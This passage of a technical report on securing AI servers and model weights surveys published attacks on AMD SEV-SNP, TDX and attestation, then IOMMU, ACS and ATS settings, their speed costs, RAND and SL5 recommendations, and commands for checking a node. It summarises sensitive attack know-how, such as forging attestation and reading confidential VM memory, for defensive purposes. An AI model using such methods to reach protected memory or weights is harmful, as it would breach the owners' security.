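The researchers believe the security processor reads its entries back to check them. The card returned the right values, so startup finished without an error. But part of the real RMP in main memory was still blank, including the entry that should have protected the table itself, so the hypervisor could rewrite the table.

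The VM's memory was still encrypted, so the researchers needed a way to get plaintext. They turned on debugging for a confidential VM whose owner had disabled it, then used the security processor's debugging commands to read and change the VM's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts.

They could also fake attestation. SEV-SNP normally measures a VM's software when the VM starts and signs a report containing the measurement. The researchers copied the measurement of a harmless VM into a malicious one. The security processor then signed a report that described the harmless software, so a customer who checked the report could have sent model weights to the malicious VM.

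Confining the card with IOMMU page tables wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the card didn't use DMA to attack the host. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS. An ordinary tenant doesn't have that control, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect against an attacker who does. Compromising the BMC might be a first step, since some BMCs can rewrite the chip that stores the BIOS. However, the server may check the BIOS's signature before running it.

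The researchers tested one EPYC 9135. They think the two previous EPYC generations may also be vulnerable but had no suitable machines to test. AMD dates its security firmware fix to 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in December, so many servers may still lack the full fix. *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, calls the attack software-only. It needs no physical tampering if the server already contains a suitable card.

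An attacker with physical access to an AMD or Intel server can also stop chosen writes from reaching memory. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) did this in *DDRop* with a small board they built to fit between the processor and a memory module. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly, because neither SEV-SNP nor TDX checks that encrypted data is current. On TDX, the researchers used this to put a confidential VM into debug mode and forge attestation reports.

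AMD doesn't plan to defend against attacks of this kind. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD's response to an earlier attack on the memory bus, said that physical attacks were outside what SEV-SNP is designed to stop. A customer who rents confidential VMs therefore still has to trust anyone who can open the server.

### What attestation proves

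Attestation gives good evidence that a device is genuine and started with known firmware. For an NVIDIA GPU, Gu and colleagues describe a check with several stages:

1. Software in the confidential VM collects five certificates that link the GPU's unique key to NVIDIA. It replaces the last one with its own trusted copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied it.
2. It asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
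3. It requests a signed report from the GPU. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's expected values for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.

A counterfeit card fails this check because it lacks a key that NVIDIA has certified. Altered firmware should produce a different hash. Attestation therefore helps against swapped cards and malicious updates, as long as someone checks the result before giving the device any secrets.

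A bug in genuine firmware doesn't change the hash. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) write in *AMD SEV-SNP*, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." GPUBreach exploited official NVIDIA driver releases, which a check that accepted official releases would have passed. A report on what a network card loaded at startup wouldn't have revealed Duflot and Perez's attack either, because they left the stored firmware unchanged.

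The verifier can at least reject versions with known bugs if it checks the firmware's security version as well as its signature. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which covers an earlier flaw in the routing of SEV-SNP's memory accesses, lists the lowest security version that a verifier should accept for each processor.

The signature is only as reliable as the manufacturer's protection of the signing keys. Asad and colleagues note that researchers have extracted the secret used to derive attestation keys from the first generation of SEV-SNP processors, which let them forge reports for those chips. Attestation reduces the number of companies and administrators a customer has to trust, but makes a mistake by the chip's manufacturer more serious.

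A server can contain devices that don't support attestation, such as older drives. A confidential VM can deny these devices access to its private memory and still exchange encrypted data with them through bounce buffers.

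## How should an operator configure and check a node?

An operator should have the IOMMU translate addresses for every device that works with translation on, and then confirm this on the running server, because the actual setting can differ from what the boot option requested. Some vendors advise against translation for single-tenant AI clusters. The disagreement is partly about speed and partly about whether to treat the operator's own network cards, drives and GPUs as possible sources of attack.

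### Are strict settings worth the cost?

AMD recommends passthrough mode for its Instinct accelerators. NVIDIA's NCCL guidance recommends disabling ACS on servers without virtual machines. For Grace Blackwell systems, however, NVIDIA requires a specific mix of ACS settings and warns against forcing ACS off. Looser settings suit a cluster where one company owns all the hardware and runs all the jobs, because an intruder with administrator rights on such a server can already read its memory through the CPU. The weights are also in GPU memory, and if a switch sends traffic straight from a network card to a GPU, the IOMMU doesn't check it in any mode. Strict settings could therefore slow the server down and still leave that direct path to the weights open.

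The case for stricter settings rests on work by Markettos and colleagues on hostile peripherals, by Lin and colleagues on hijacked GPUs, and by Eclypsium on DPUs and BMCs. A DGX B300 has eight cluster network cards, two DPUs and ten drives, each with its own firmware. In passthrough mode, an attacker who takes over any one of them can read all of host memory, which may include copies of the weights, keys to encrypted weight files, and passwords for other servers.

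The risk of a hijacked GPU strengthens this case. An ordinary user's program can start the attack, and a fix to NVIDIA's driver protects the host only if the IOMMU is translating.

Tiemann and colleagues noted in 2022 that every earlier attack on the IOMMU they knew of had relied on a misconfiguration or a software flaw. This suggests that the settings matter.

Translation protects far more memory than strict invalidation, though arguments about speed often treat the two as one choice. Strict mode adds protection only for recently released pages, but researchers have shown that a malicious device can use those pages to leak other devices' data. Translation should therefore normally be on, even on a single-tenant cluster, and strict mode is worth using if it doesn't slow the operator's own jobs much.

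### What RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels for AI developers. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Its advice on hardware becomes much stricter at the higher levels:

- **SL3:** Buy servers and peripherals from suppliers that someone has reviewed for security. Install critical updates on production systems within seven days, including firmware updates. Don't keep weights on machines that also run less secure software.
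- **SL4:** Stop trusting general-purpose hardware at the points that matter most for security, and use confidential computing to protect weights in use.
- **SL5:** Strongly limit who can supply hardware, inspect devices regularly and disable most communication at the hardware level.

The experts RAND consulted also disagreed about measures that would significantly reduce productivity, which were the most controversial ones at SL4 and SL5. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although RAND didn't consider it ready for production in mid-2024.

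*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists. It requires an AI accelerator to block the host from sensitive parts of the accelerator's memory, whether the host uses DMA or another method. The accelerator must control this protection itself, so that even an administrator on the host can't turn it off. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs don't meet this requirement because their memory isolation depends on the CPU's confidential computing features.

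This requirement protects the accelerator from the host, whereas an IOMMU mainly protects the host from devices. The draft also requires accelerators to run only signed code, which would block a program like GPUBreach's unless the attacker could get it signed. It doesn't specify an IOMMU mode, and it leaves startup checks for other components to existing standards. An operator could therefore meet the draft's accelerator requirements and still have a network card that can read all of host memory.

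Both documents also recommend limiting how fast data can leave the protected systems, a defence that works even after a DMA attack has succeeded. A network card might copy a GPU's 288 GB in six seconds, but sending it out at RAND's example limit of 400 KB per hour for a server would take about 82 years. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce such a limit at the edge of the area that holds the weights. Servers inside could still exchange data at full speed, so training could continue normally.

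### How much speed does translation cost?

*Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking* (2023) provides the most detailed measurements at these speeds. The researchers sent TCP traffic through the Linux kernel to a server with an Intel Ice Lake processor and a 200 Gb/s ConnectX-6 card. With standard 1,500-byte packets, the server received about 185 Gb/s with the IOMMU off and about 150 Gb/s with translation in lazy mode, a loss of about 19%.

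The delay came from IOTLB misses rather than the CPU, which was never more than about 60% busy when translation was on. A server can have only a limited number of DMA transfers in progress, so throughput falls when each one takes longer. Earlier experiments suggested that some Intel IOTLBs hold only 64 translations and that each miss adds about 330 nanoseconds. In the 2023 tests, each MiB of data caused roughly 400 to 500 misses, or more than 6 million misses per second at 130 Gb/s.

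Lost packets cause more misses because the kernel has to hold some buffers for longer, which scatters the addresses the card uses next. Dropping about 3% of packets increased misses by up to 2.5 times.

With 2 MiB mappings, throughput was almost the same as with the IOMMU off. One 2 MiB entry covers as much memory as 512 ordinary 4 KiB entries, so the IOTLB needs far fewer of them. For small packets, *User Space Network Drivers* (2019) reported that translation reduced performance by 62% with 4 KiB pages but had no effect with 2 MiB pages. However, a larger mapping gives the card access to more memory at once, so the kernel must keep unrelated data out of it.

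| Year | Network speed | Protection | Workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 Gb/s | Translation, lazy | Kernel TCP, 1,500-byte packets | About 150 Gb/s, compared with 185 with the IOMMU off |
| 2023 | 200 Gb/s | Translation with 2 MiB mappings | Same | Almost no loss |
| 2023 | 100 Gb/s | Translation, lazy | Kernel TCP on three Intel generations | No loss on Ice Lake, but some on the older Skylake and Cascade Lake |
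| 2021 | 100 Gb/s and above | DAMN, which keeps network data in separate memory | Network traffic | Same speed as with the IOMMU off |

The DAMN result comes from the abstract of a talk, Linux Plumbers Conference's *The Case for Memory Segregation* (2021).

There is less evidence on strict invalidation at these speeds. Markuze and colleagues measured the fivefold difference between bounce buffers and strict mode on a 40 Gb/s network in 2016. In *Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection*, Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report that studies of production data centres found that memory protection greatly reduced throughput and made the slowest requests take orders of magnitude longer. Their design provides the strongest protection with almost none of this slowdown. It gives neighbouring buffers neighbouring addresses, so the IOMMU can find their translations faster, and it clears several old translations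 together before the driver reuses any of them. A copy of their code, xlab-uiuc's *F&S*, is a patch for Linux 6.0.3, so an operator would have to build and maintain a modified kernel to use it.

All the 2023 figures in the table are for TCP, but most training traffic uses RDMA. A TCP driver constantly maps and releases buffers, whereas a training program usually registers its memory once and reuses it. Strict mode adds work only when the kernel releases a mapping, so it should have little effect on transfers between GPUs. If those transfers go straight through a PCIe switch, the IOMMU doesn't slow them down. Sending them up through the IOMMU can slow them down a lot, as Yan's virtual machine tests showed, but that slowdown comes mainly from the ACS setting.

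The TCP results are more relevant to loading training data, saving checkpoints over an ordinary network connection and serving users. An operator can measure the effect by running the same training job for an hour in each of passthrough, lazy and strict modes and comparing the average time per training step. If the difference between lazy and strict is within normal variation, the operator has little reason to choose lazy.

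### Three configurations

These are starting points for three common kinds of AI server. They are based on the vendors' requirements and on attacks that researchers have demonstrated, but no single vendor recommends them in this form.

| | Bare-metal training node | Virtual machine with assigned GPUs | Confidential inference node |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IOMMU mode** | Translation, and strict if tests show little slowdown | Strict translation for the host's own devices as well as the tenant's | Strict translation. SEV-SNP won't start in passthrough mode |
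| **ACS** | The settings that `rdma_topo` generates for the server | On at every port, with the exception for translated requests only if ATS is on | On at every port |
| **ATS** | Off, unless the platform needs it | Off, unless the tenant needs fast GPUDirect RDMA | Off, unless the platform needs it |
| **Who may register RDMA memory** | Only the account that runs the training job | The tenant, through its own virtual function | Only the confidential VM, and only shared pages that hold encrypted data |
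| **Firmware controls** | Signed firmware, a minimum version for each device, and a separate management network | The same, plus a firmware check or reinstall between tenants | The same, plus attestation of the CPU and GPU before the VM receives the key to the weights |
| **Attackers still unaddressed** | A compromised network card that reads GPU memory through the switch, or a hijacked server in the same job | A tenant who takes over a card's firmware, and the cloud provider itself | Someone who opens the server, or who exploits a flaw in the CPU's security firmware |

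On an Intel training node, the boot options for the first row are `intel_iommu=on iommu.passthrough=0 iommu.strict=1`. The operator should then check that GPUDirect RDMA still works. If it doesn't, Linux can put only the affected network cards in passthrough mode. Those cards could then read all of host memory, but the drives, DPUs and BMC would still be confined.

The `pci=noats` option isn't suitable for a Grace server, because it turns ATS off for every device and the GPU there relies on ATS. Virtual machines on Grace need a recent kernel. NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations* lists patches from several Linux releases, including 6.13, 6.14 and 6.17, so an older kernel may lack some of them.

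The virtual machine involves the hardest choice, because turning on ATS restores the speed of GPUDirect RDMA but relies on the network card to keep tenants apart. A provider can avoid that choice by renting all of a server's GPUs to one tenant, so that no other tenant's GPU is behind the same switch. A compromised card would still put the host's memory at risk.

A confidential node suits inference better than training because it cannot transfer data directly between network cards and protected GPU memory. The operator also has to decide which firmware versions to accept, because a check that accepts any firmware with a valid signature would allow a server that is still vulnerable to Mior.

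Buyers can make firmware easier to control by asking for standard management features. The Open Compute Project's *GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces* lists SPDM for attestation and PLDM for firmware updates. With both, an operator can check and update accelerators from different manufacturers in the same way.

*Flashless/Streaming Boot using OCP, PCIe, and DMTF Standards* (Sampath, 2024) proposes a more radical approach, in which devices receive their firmware each time they start instead of reading it from their own flash chips. Attackers could then no longer use a device's flash chip to keep malicious firmware across restarts. They could still exploit a bug in the running firmware, but would have to do it again after every restart.

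### Checking a running server

The kernel's boot messages are the easiest place to start, and `dmesg | grep -i iommu` finds most of the relevant ones. On recent kernels, one line shows the default mode as "Translated" or "Passthrough", and another shows whether invalidation is strict or lazy. These lines describe the kernel's policy and can appear even on a machine with no working IOMMU. The message "DMAR: IOMMU enabled" is also misleading, because Linux prints it when it reads `intel_iommu=on`, before it has found the hardware. A line for each device showing that Linux has added it to an IOMMU group is better evidence.

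The administrator should then check the mode of every group, because the IOMMU driver can choose a different mode for a particular device. Linux reports it in `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups/<number>/type`:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `identity` | Passthrough |
| `DMA-FQ` | Translation with lazy invalidation |
| `DMA` | Translation with strict invalidation |

If the `iommu_groups` directory is empty, Linux isn't using an IOMMU for any device. Each group's `type` file gives the group's default mode, so it doesn't describe the page tables in use while a virtual machine controls the device. For a GPU assigned to a tenant, the administrator should also check that VFIO controls the GPU and that VFIO's no-IOMMU mode is off.

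Running `lspci -vvv` as an administrator shows the ACS and ATS settings. `ACSCap` lists what a port supports, and `ACSCtl` shows which settings are on (`+`) or off (`-`), so `ReqRedir+` in `ACSCtl` means request redirect is on. It's easy to confuse the two lines, or to check the GPU instead of the switch port above it, which has the important ACS settings. ATS is set on the device itself, and `ATSCtl: Enable+` means it is on.

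On supported NVIDIA servers, `rdma_topo check` compares the live ACS settings with the ones the server needs for GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA says each device's driver must be loaded first, so that the device is in the right IOMMU group. An administrator can preview the settings with `rdma_topo write-grub-acs --dry-run`, apply them by rerunning the command without that flag, restart the server and then run the check. The check shows whether the server is set up for fast transfers, not whether it is secure. On some servers the recommended settings turn ACS off, so passing the check means the short route is open.

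IOMMU faults appear in the kernel log too. The messages usually begin with `DMAR` on Intel and `AMD-Vi` on AMD, and they include the device and the address. The operator should send them to another machine, because an intruder with administrator rights can delete local logs. If a network card has run for months without faults and suddenly causes several, the operator should investigate, although the cause may be a driver update.

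An operator should repeat these checks after every kernel, BIOS or driver update. Updates can change the defaults, and an old script or package may turn ACS off again after the server boots.

### What the checks miss

An empty fault log can mean that no device has misbehaved or that the IOMMU isn't checking anything. A server in passthrough mode normally records no memory faults. The log also omits requests that go straight from one device to another, forged requests that the IOMMU accepts as already translated, and attacks that use only permitted pages, such as GPUBreach's attack on NVIDIA's driver.

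The checks also depend on components that an attacker may control. A compromised kernel can show an administrator false settings. `lspci` reads a device's ATS setting from the device's own registers, so malicious hardware can falsely report that ATS is off. The switch port's setting is better evidence because the device doesn't control it, unless the switch is built into the device, as it is in the ConnectX-8.

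None of these commands shows what happened before Linux started. On motherboards with faulty pre-boot protection, such as the MSI models in Vulners' *CVE-2025-14303*, Linux could still turn on the IOMMU, and the boot messages would look normal. The operator has to find out from the server maker, or by testing, whether the pre-boot protection works.

The most direct test is to put a programmable PCIe board in a spare server with the same hardware and settings, and have the board try to read a page that the kernel hasn't mapped for it. The read should fail and the log should record a fault. The operator can repeat the test during startup, with requests marked as already translated, and against a GPU behind the same switch. Thiergart and colleagues similarly recommend testing a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the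 accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.
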